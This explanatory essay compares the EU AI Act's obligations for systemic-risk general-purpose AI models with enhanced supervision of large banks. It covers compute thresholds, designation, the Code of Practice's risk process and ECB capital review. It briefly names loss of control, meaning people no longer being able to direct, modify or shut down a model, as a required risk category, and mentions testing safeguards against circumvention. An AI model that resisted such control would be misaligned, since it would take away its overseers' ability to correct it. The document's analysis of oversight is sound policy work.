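# EU Obligations for Systemic-Risk AI Models Compared with Enhanced Supervision of Banks

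## Two kinds of oversight and two meanings of systemic risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets rules for AI systems and the models underneath them. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Examples include the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider has some basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, officially called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models), have additional duties.

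The largest banks have had their own top tier of oversight since the 2008 financial crisis. They hold extra capital, undergo stress tests, write plans for their own failure and deal with a standing team of supervisors. The AI and banking tiers share a good deal of vocabulary, especially "systemic risk", but they come from different branches of law, and the term means something different in each.

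### What the provider of a systemic-risk model owes

Article 55 of the Act, whose text is at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, contains four duties:

- The provider must evaluate the model by standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
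- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.
- It must keep the model, and the physical infrastructure it sits on, adequately secure against cyberattack.

According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory preamble to its articles, providers should evaluate a model above all before its first release, and may use either their own staff or independent outsiders to test it. They should continue to assess risks for as long as the model is in use, and protect it against accidental leaks and unauthorised releases as well as theft. A provider can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice, or can propose another adequate means for the Commission to assess.

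The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024). The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the Commission's powers to do so began on 2 August 2026. That is why The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply. An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus, did not change the wording of the four duties, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows.

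### Capital, licences and the lesson of 2008

Bank supervision starts from whether a bank can absorb its losses. Suppose a bank has lent €100 million, using €92 million from depositors and other creditors and €8 million from its owners, which is its capital. If borrowers default on €5 million, the owners bear the whole loss. If borrowers default on €10 million, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. Depositors who fear insolvency will rush to withdraw their money, which can cause even a bank with good loans to fail.

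For that reason, a company may not take deposits without a licence, and a licensed bank is under prudential supervision, which is continuing official oversight of whether it can survive losses. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest euro-area banks. According to the National Bank of Belgium's *Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM)*, the ECB can grant and withdraw licences, inspect banks on site and set higher capital requirements.

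Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each bank was sound on its own, an approach called microprudential supervision. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, described American regulation at the time of the crisis as "institution specific". This approach can miss risks that arise when many banks act the same way. A bank that sells bonds in a falling market to protect its own capital is acting prudently, but if every bank sells the same bonds in the same week, the price collapses and they all lose capital. Oversight of the system as a whole is called macroprudential. In 2007 and 2008, a shock in one part of American mortgage lending grew into a global crisis, and European lawmakers afterwards blamed supervisors for failing to see risk building up across the system.

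In 2010 the Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, agreed the standards known as Basel III. These raised the amount and quality of capital banks must hold, required enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and came with a surcharge for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which are identified each year using an international scoring method. Basel standards have no legal force until a jurisdiction enacts them, and the EU enacted most of this package in 2013. The Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM), in which the ECB and national authorities supervise euro-area banks together, started on 4 November 2014, according to *Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM)* by the CSSF, Luxembourg's financial regulator. The ECB now directly supervises more than 100 banks, which hold around 85% of banking assets in the participating countries.

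*Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) founded the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) as the European Union's macroprudential body. The board monitors the whole financial system and issues warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or justify not acting. It does not supervise banks itself. According to the regulation, system-wide oversight is pointless unless it changes how supervisors treat individual firms. The G-SIB surcharge applies this principle by requiring an individual bank to hold more capital to protect the others.

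### A product on the market and a firm with a licence

The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems instead follow the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for laws on goods such as toys and machinery. Under that template, a law sets requirements and technical standards supply the detail. A manufacturer whose product conforms puts the CE mark on it and may sell it anywhere in the single market. Providers of most high-risk AI systems check conformity themselves.

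*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes how the EU added general-purpose models to the Act late in the legislative process. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission treated the provider of an AI system much as safety law treats a manufacturer, and asked the developers of underlying models only to cooperate. EU governments settled their negotiating position on 6 December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. A year later, negotiators agreed on a new risk category for the most capable models, with a two-level structure like that of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

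Systemic-risk models carry no CE mark, but the AI Act still regulates them like products, because its duties attach to a model that someone places on the market. A provider can have one model inside the tier and another outside it, and needs no licence for either. Bank law attaches to the licensed firm, so the supervisor looks at the whole balance sheet, whichever line of business is losing money. Article 55 contains nothing about whether a provider can pay its debts, so a rich company and a nearly bankrupt one with the same dangerous model owe identical duties.

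The distinction is not perfectly sharp. The second duty covers risks from development, so it applies to a company's internal work before there is a product to sell, and the recitals mention internal governance as one way of meeting it.

### What "systemic" means in each law

The ESRB regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. The financial system means all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. The definition therefore concerns disruption in a named system that could cause harm outside it.

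The academic definition of systemic risk that lawyers cite most often comes from the economist George Kaufman and the lawyer Kenneth Scott. *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) defines it as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to breakdowns in its parts, shown by most or all of the parts moving together. An earlier paper, *Does Bank Regulation Retard or Contribute to Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2001), separates three ways it could arise: a large shock can hit all banks from outside, one failure can pass from bank to bank along a chain of debts, or one failure can lead depositors and investors to reassess every bank that resembles the failed one.

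Article 3(65) of the AI Act instead defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, through the companies and products that build on the model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than a set amount of computation.

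Article 3(65) of the AI Act does not identify a system whose breakdown is feared, though "the market" and "society" come closest. The recitals mention a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, but only in a long list of risks that includes weapons development, cyberattacks, loss of human control, bias and disinformation. If a frontier model helped a group build a biological weapon, that would be a central case of systemic risk under the Act, although it would not resemble banks failing together. If thousands of lenders relied on the same mediocre, older model and it misjudged borrowers in the same way everywhere, the case would fit Kaufman and Scott's definition very well. It is doubtful that Article 3(65) would cover it, because the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities.

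### The critics

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that researchers in finance have for decades traced systemic risk to the interaction of parts, whereas the AI Act defines it by the properties of single models. They mainly criticise the word "specific" in the Act's definition, which they find open to three readings. It could mean that the whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models, which would exclude almost every risk, since older models can also assist cyberattacks or spread disinformation. It could mean that the level of risk is markedly higher in the most advanced models. Or it could mean only that the risk comes from capabilities these models have, whether or not other models share them. They prefer the third reading but reluctantly conclude that the second is the law.

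On the second reading, a large risk does not count as systemic if it is equally large in older models. Hacker and colleagues use hallucination, the confident production of false statements, as their test case. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated at a rate of 40% and the more advanced GPT-4 at 29%. A harm that shrinks as models improve is hard to call specific to the best ones, however many people it affects. Hacker and colleagues also object that a model could lose its systemic status merely because newer models overtook it, even if its users and dangers stayed the same. The fixed computation threshold weakens this objection, because an old model above the threshold remains subject to the presumption until the Commission changes the threshold.

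They also object to the required impact on the EU market, because discrimination or damage to democratic debate may be grave without showing up as a market effect. They think a court could read "market" broadly enough to include fundamental rights, but they would rather delete the phrase.

This disagreement is partly about terminology. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may limit the Article 55 duties to a few large models, to spare small companies or concentrate enforcement, but they want lawmakers to state that choice openly instead of hiding it in the definition of the risk. The definition also has a practical effect, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess "systemic risks". A narrow definition therefore reduces what the provider must look for, even in a model that is clearly in the tier.

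In *Regulating Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) argues that the term "systemic risk" stands in for ignorance about what these models may do. The law does not settle which risks count, so in practice providers decide much of this through their own risk assessments and their part in drafting the Code of Practice. Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure over harder questions about rights. There is also a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems built from them. A chatbot or office tool that runs on a systemic-risk model may itself count as minimal risk and be subject to very few obligations, even though the model's dangers reach people through such tools.

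Both papers somewhat overstate how well finance defines systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues call it "well defined" there, but Kaufman and Scott opened their article by observing that the term has no clear definition. Six years later, after the crash, the economist John Taylor, in *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, found it still "vague and amorphous" and doubted that it could be used to identify systemically important firms in advance. Finance's advantage over AI lies more in having things to count (balance sheets, debts between banks, and past failures) than in having a better definition.

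That is also the best reply to the critics. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an article from the business school INSEAD, points out that financial supervisors can fit their models to data from earlier crises, while for AI there is "no history to build on". If so, lawmakers can either wait for that history or write a loose precautionary category now and fill in the details later. Kutterer suggests that limited knowledge may explain why the Act lets a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. A long record does not guarantee a well-placed threshold either. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, was below the size at which the strictest American scrutiny began.

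The reply justifies having the category but gives much less support to how it is defined. Precaution is a reason to define the category broadly, so it is hard to reconcile with a definition that leaves out whatever older models can also do. The reply also does not answer Carey's worry about who fills in the missing details. There is now some evidence of harm, since Hacker and colleagues point to the Grok chatbot's production of sexualised images of real people, without their consent, at scale on the platform X. But one such episode is far too little to calculate a safety margin from, in the way a supervisor calculates capital from past loan losses.

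### Four tests of heavier oversight

Which tier is more demanding depends on what its required documents lead to, and four questions help assess this. Counting duties does not settle the comparison, because both tiers require extensive documentation. Even a bank's living will, its plan for recovery or an orderly wind-down, is a document.

1. Does the tier force the firm to hold resources or change its product? A capital requirement does, because the bank has to find the money or shrink. A duty to assess a risk does so only if the provider must then restrict, alter or withhold the model when the assessment comes out badly.
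2. Does the supervisor form its own judgement? Checking that a company's risk assessment is complete is one job. Testing the model or the balance sheet independently, and being able to overrule the company's conclusion, is another and much more demanding one.
3. Is contact continuous? Each bank under direct ECB supervision has a joint team of ECB and national staff who follow it year-round. The alternative is a supervisor who hears from the firm when a filing falls due or something has gone wrong.
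4. Can the supervisor intervene before harm occurs? The ECB can demand more capital from a bank that is still solvent. For a model, the equivalent would be delaying a release or ordering a restriction because of a risk, with no incident yet to point to. It also matters whether the supervisor has the staff and the information to use such a power in time.

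## How AI models and banks are placed in the top tier

A provider initially decides whether its own model belongs in the AI Act's top tier, mainly by adding up the computation used to train it. Public authorities classify banks, using figures that every large bank must report. The two methods also measure different things. Because the AI test relies mainly on training computation, a model with hardly any customers could be in the top tier while one that half of Europe's hospitals relied on was not.

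### Counting computation

A provider first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose, because only a general-purpose AI model can become a systemic-risk model. Article 3(63) of the Act defines general-purpose models without a numerical threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, which summarises the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The threshold is only indicative, so a model above it may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be versatile enough.

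Article 51, as currently worded in the European Commission's *Article 51*, provides two routes into the tier. A model enters if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once the total computation used for training exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure for general-purpose models. Although the law treats computation as evidence of capability, computation is the test in practice, because the Commission does not expect the provider of a model below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or carry out the safety and security duties unless it has designated that model.

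Developers usually estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and roughly four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

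6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the threshold. The model would have crossed it after about 4.1 trillion tokens, just over a quarter of the way through training.

A provider may instead estimate training compute from the hardware it used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand of these chips a year. Real training runs need more chips or more time, since chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

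The computation total includes the main training run (pre-training) and, under the Act's recitals, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material produced by other software. The European Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data and the computation originally used to train the model that produced the data. Heim and Koessler would have counted pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That argument is weaker now that developers have begun to use far more computation for reinforcement learning after pre-training.

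### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or within two weeks of it becoming known that the model will cross it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Providers will usually know beforehand because, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computation in advance. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before a large pre-training run begins. A developer that had settled on Llama's dimensions would know before training whether the model would cross the threshold, so the AI Office can learn of a model before there is anything to test.

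The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever names the provider sells them under. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a whole new model and far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

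With its notification, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The obvious evidence is test results showing that the model performs worse than the most advanced ones. Safeguards generally do not help, because the European Commission considers that they reduce a model's risk but do not change the fact that the model presents it. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and stop only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument.

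Designation covers models that the presumption misses. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It must have regard to Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The annex has seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
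- the computation used, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
- the number of registered end-users

Annex XIII gives no weights for its criteria and no passing score. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the annex can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 grants this right only to these providers. It sets no equivalent timetable for a provider whose rebuttal failed, though the Commission may include conditions for a future reassessment in its decision.

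### Scoring a global bank

The Basel Committee's method for identifying G-SIBs starts from a sample of the world's largest banks, about 75 of them by total exposures plus a few others. It compares each bank with the whole sample in five categories, which carry equal weight. Most categories combine several indicators. Cross-border activity, for example, is half what people and firms abroad owe the bank and half what the bank owes them. A hypothetical bank might have these shares:

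| Category | What it counts | Bank's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Size | All exposures, on and off the balance sheet | 3% |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities issued | 2% |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting and trading volume | 4% |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale | 3% |
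| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 3% |

The five shares average 3%. The committee expresses scores in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this bank scores 300. The cut-off is 130, an average share of 1.3%, so the bank is well inside the tier. Its score also determines how much extra capital it must hold.

The method caps the substitutability score at 500 points so that a bank which dominates the safekeeping of securities does not rise too far in the ranking on that business alone. A national supervisor can also propose adding a bank that scores below 130 if it has good evidence that the indicators miss something. This power is the nearest banking equivalent to designation under Annex XIII, but it supplements a score anyone can check, whereas the AI Act has only a list of considerations.

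The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes the resulting list each November. Its 2025 list contained 29 banks, seven of them from the euro area.

### The ECB's wider net

Most banks under direct ECB supervision are far below the G-SIB cut-off. The 2013 regulation that created the SSM uses a lower and simpler test, called significance. A banking group is significant if its assets exceed €30 billion. It can also qualify if its assets exceed both €5 billion and 20% of its home country's GDP, if it is one of the three most significant banks in its country, or if it does a large share of its business in other participating countries. A bank also qualifies if it has requested or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds.

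The alternatives to the €30 billion asset test matter in small countries. Bank of Valletta in Malta has well under €30 billion in assets, but its failure would be a national emergency there, and the ECB supervises it directly. The ECB has directly supervised between about 110 and 115 groups in recent years. It can also take over supervision of a smaller bank from a national authority when it thinks consistent supervision requires this. A group that no longer meets any of the criteria usually stays under the ECB for three more years before returning to national supervision, which prevents banks near the thresholds from moving back and forth.

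A bank with more than €30 billion in assets can argue that particular circumstances make the label inappropriate, much as a provider can try to rebut the AI presumption. Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a German state development bank, argued that its business carried so little risk that German authorities could supervise it adequately. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected its appeal because the bank had to show that direct ECB supervision was inappropriate, not just that national supervision would be adequate. No court has yet had to decide how strict the corresponding AI test is, but the word "exceptionally" in Article 52 suggests that it is also strict.

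### An input to a model and the footprint of a firm

The AI method uses the amount of computation that went into training a model to predict what the model might be able to do, before anyone uses it. The G-SIB indicators instead measure how much the rest of the financial system already depends on a bank, based on how much business it does, who would lose money if it failed, and whether competitors could take over its work.

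The two regimes also differ in what they classify, since the AI Act applies to models and bank law to firms. A bank cannot avoid the top tier by dividing its loans among ten subsidiaries, because supervisors score the whole group. A provider that separately trained ten models at 9 × 10^24 FLOP each would use nine times the threshold in total, but none of the models would trigger the presumption. This would be a poor way to avoid the law, because ten middling models cannot replace one excellent model. It could still happen in the ordinary course of business at a company that sells many specialised models and is deeply embedded in the economy.

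The presumption does not take into account how many users a model has or how much anyone depends on its provider. If a hospital software company built a product on a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and most hospitals in the EU came to rely on that product, the model would stay outside the tier unless the Commission designated it. Annex XIII would help the Commission do so, because it presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market once the provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But that presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

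Annex XIII also contains no counterpart to substitutability. Ten thousand companies that use a model to draft advertisements could switch to a rival within days, while a single payment network that had built its fraud checks around the model might need a year. Under the annex, the companies would count for far more than the network, because the measure is based on the number of users and not on how hard it would be for them to leave. The hospital example has the same problem, since a model whose only direct customer is one software company has one business user. The Commission could probably take such dependence into account when judging impact, but none of the seven criteria requires it to.

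Lawmakers did consider reach, and a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows thresholds to "take into account" how many users a model may affect. Heim and Koessler give the best reason for leaving users out of the initial filter: nobody knows their number before release. Computation can be estimated before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without seeing trade secrets. It is also hard to game, because cutting computation generally produces a weaker model.

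Heim and Koessler concede that computation is a crude measure of risk. They also note that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. They would use computation to decide which models deserve scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny to decide which safeguards are necessary. This is a convincing case for computation as a first filter, but it does not explain why the Act lacks an automatic second filter after release, when the provider knows how many people use its model. Heim and Koessler suggest combining computation with user numbers to catch the most widely used models.

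One similarity between the methods is that both assess how much harm is possible before considering how well the firm manages the danger. The G-SIB score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, regardless of how likely failure is, so a bank does not get a lower score for being very safe. The Commission similarly refuses to count safeguards in a rebuttal.

The two regimes also differ in who checks the figures. Banks report the G-SIB data through supervisors who already know their accounts. Even so, some banks shrink certain activities just before the year-end count, and in 2024 the Basel Committee proposed averaging the figures over the year to discourage this. AI providers calculate their own computation figures. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil society groups and researchers object that the Act's most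 demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about computation. A reported figure of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, needs much more checking than an honest report of four times the threshold.

### The protein model outside the tier

A model must first count as general-purpose, and one that doesn't is excluded however dangerous it is. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) test this requirement on ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence or structure, or keywords for its function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version is free to download, while larger ones are available only through the developer's service, which filters requests for safety.

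Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, and they cite other researchers who doubt that such tools add much to real-world risk. But their legal argument relies only on the possibility that ESM3 could make an attack easier. If ESM3 were in the top tier, its provider would have to assess the danger and, if necessary, restrict access.

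The Act's text leaves unclear whether ESM3, a protein model, counts as a general-purpose model. Its recitals name biological weapons among the systemic risks, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences. Another recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Yet the Act never defines "significant generality", and its examples of versatile models handle text, audio, images or video. The Commission's guidelines favor excluding ESM3. In them, the Commission ties generality to language because it considers that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities, and it lists models of weather or physical systems as out of scope. The Commission almost certainly did not mean to include the "language" of proteins, which ESM3 works with.

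Article 51 allows the Commission to designate only general-purpose models, so a protein model could match the annex's example of biological sequences exactly and still be ineligible. Similarly, a hedge fund cannot become a G-SIB, however large and indebted it is, because it is not a bank.

The free version of ESM3 is the easiest to misuse and the hardest to bring into the tier, partly because of a further obstacle that Qureshi and colleagues miss. ESM3's developers reported about 10^24 FLOP for their largest model, which is above the general-purpose threshold of 10^23 and below the systemic-risk threshold. For the free version, which is the smallest, one pass through 771 billion tokens works out at only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if the Commission dropped the language requirement, it would still have to make an exception on computation for this version.

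Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission read "generality" more broadly, designate ESM3 and revise its guidelines to match. The Commission could do this without new legislation, but the designation would be open to challenge. The Commission would have to defend both a broad reading of "general-purpose" and a finding that a protein model is equivalent to the most advanced general models. Their slower alternative is to amend Article 51 so that a model can enter the tier without being general-purpose, and the Commission would no longer have to defend the broad reading. They also mention export controls and biotechnology law, which may suit the problem better than a tier designed around chatbots.

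### A list that nobody has seen

Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. There is no sign that it had published one by early December 2026. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission declined even to comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

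Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, with extra questions about Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. The Office must therefore have its own working list of these models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code of Practice, but gives no number.

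Outsiders can only estimate the size of the tier. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would include about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, had identified more than 30 models worldwide above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to cross that threshold in the coming months. None of these figures is a count of models in the EU tier. Some of the models may never have been on sale in the EU, and several product names may refer to what the Commission considers one model. Outsiders often need confidential training details to tell whether they do.

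Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Later versions can count as the same model, so a release with a new name may still have until 2027 to comply. A company that builds its product on an AI model generally has to rely on the provider to say whether the model is in the top tier and whether the extra duties already apply to it, whereas anyone can look up whether a bank is a G-SIB.

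## Risk assessment by the company and review by the supervisor

Under the AI Act, the provider of a systemic-risk model must assess the model's risks and decide whether it is safe enough to release. A large bank similarly assesses its own risks every year to work out how much capital it needs. The ECB then forms its own view of the bank and sets a capital requirement the bank must meet. By contrast, the AI Office receives the provider's conclusion and reasoning, but the provider can release the model without waiting for a reply.

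### One model under the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) turns the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. The *Code of Practice Explorer* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

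Suppose a signatory, a provider that has signed the Code, is about to train a language model that will cross 10^25 FLOP. It first needs a Safety and Security Framework, the document that explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risks in all its models. The signatory must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. The Framework has to cover:

- the points in training and use at which the company will run quick tests
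- the criteria by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable
- the safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous, and when it expects them to reach the next level of danger
- who inside the company is responsible for what

Under the Code, a company need only give a "high-level description" of most of this, so it has considerable discretion. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a template Framework for companies to adapt and marked which parts come from the Code or the Act.

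Next comes the search for risks. A signatory must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights, but it decides itself whether the risks it finds meet the Act's definition. The fixed list therefore addresses only part of Carey's complaint that providers choose which risks count. A company cannot leave out biological weapons, but it can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk and assess it no further.

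The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk. One for biological weapons might involve a biology graduate who has a laboratory but no experience of growing pathogens. The company gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as research papers, incident records and interviews with experts. It tests the model, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability, a score or a description in words. It will often be a description, because there are too few past cases to calculate a rate.

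### Where the signatory draws the line

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a signatory normally defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. For biological weapons, a company might define three:

1. The model gives the graduate no more help than a textbook would.
2. The model can guide the graduate through making a known pathogen.
3. The model can help an expert design a new and worse one.

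Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level, so that the company considers the next danger before its model reaches it. The company must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. But the Code does not specify the boundary between tiers or what probability of disaster is too high. Two signatories with equally capable models could set different boundaries, provided that each could justify its choice.

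If tests put the new model in the second tier, the company has to add safeguards. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or limit some abilities to vetted users. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get round them. Under the chapter's state-of-the-art principle, a company will often have to use methods at least as good as the best available, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. A signatory would therefore struggle to defend a filter that all its competitors had abandoned as too weak.

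The company then judges the risk again with its safeguards in place. If the risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria, development or release may go ahead. If not, the company must take appropriate measures before it proceeds, such as adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, restricting access, or keeping the model off the market. For a model already on the market, the measures include withdrawing it.

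The Code also requires a signatory to assign people to own each risk, to monitor it and to check the work of the others, and to give them enough resources. A committee of the board might oversee them all. Banks organise risk management in much the same way, but the ECB also vets new members of a bank's board and can reject them. The AI Office has no such power over an AI company's board.

### What reaches the AI Office, and when

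The signatory collects the results in a Model Report, where it describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and identifies conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It must also include any reports by independent evaluators, or explain why it used none.

| Document | When the AI Office receives it |
|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of the signatory confirming it |
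| Model Report | By the time the signatory places the model on the market |
| Updated Framework or Model Report | Within five business days of the signatory confirming the update |

The AI Office gets these documents without redactions, except where national security law requires them. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send a short interim report at release and the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could therefore receive the complete evidence three weeks after the public has started to use the model.

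Companies do not need the AI Office's approval to release a model. The Act does not require it, so a code written under the Act could hardly have done so. The chapter's drafters acknowledge difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but believe the result is the best framework of its kind, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

After release, the signatory must update the Model Report whenever it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined, for example because users have found a reliable way past the filters. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also review the whole Framework at least once a year.

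The commitments on risk acceptance and safeguards cover a model's development and use as well as its sale, but the company has to give the AI Office a Model Report only when it places a model on the market. It could therefore use a more capable model internally than any it sells without having to report on it to the AI Office.

### One bank under the SREP

A bank's cycle also begins with its own assessment, called the internal capital adequacy assessment process. The bank lists its material risks, including those that the standard capital rules cover poorly, such as a heavy concentration of loans in one industry. It estimates how much it could lose on each. It then projects its capital at least three years ahead, in normal conditions and in a downturn, and sends the results to the ECB.

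The ECB uses them as one input to its yearly Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). The team responsible for the bank examines four areas: the business model, governance and risk management, risks to capital, and risks to liquidity and funding. It can challenge the bank's own estimates using the bank's regular data returns, on-site inspection findings and a year of meetings. The team then gives the bank an overall score from 1 to 4. According to the consultancy iason, a higher score means greater risk to the bank's viability.

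The review leads to a Pillar 2 requirement, the capital that the ECB requires a particular bank to hold on top of the minimum for all banks. La Banque Postale, a French bank, published its 2027 requirement in a press release, 24matins' *Notification SREP 2026* (2026). The figures below are for Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality form of capital, which consists mainly of shareholders' money and retained profits. They are percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total in which each asset counts in proportion to its risk.

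| Part of the requirement | Share of risk-weighted assets | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 4.5% | Same for every bank |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 1.266% | The ECB's judgement of this bank |
| Capital conservation buffer | 2.5% | Same for every bank |
| Other buffers | 1.235% | Mostly the bank's importance and where it lends |
| Total | 9.501% | |

The ECB used its judgement to set La Banque Postale's full Pillar 2 requirement at 2.25% of risk-weighted assets, and a bank may meet part of such a requirement with weaker forms of capital. For every €100 billion of those assets, La Banque Postale must hold €2.25 billion to meet this requirement, at least €1.27 billion of it in CET1.

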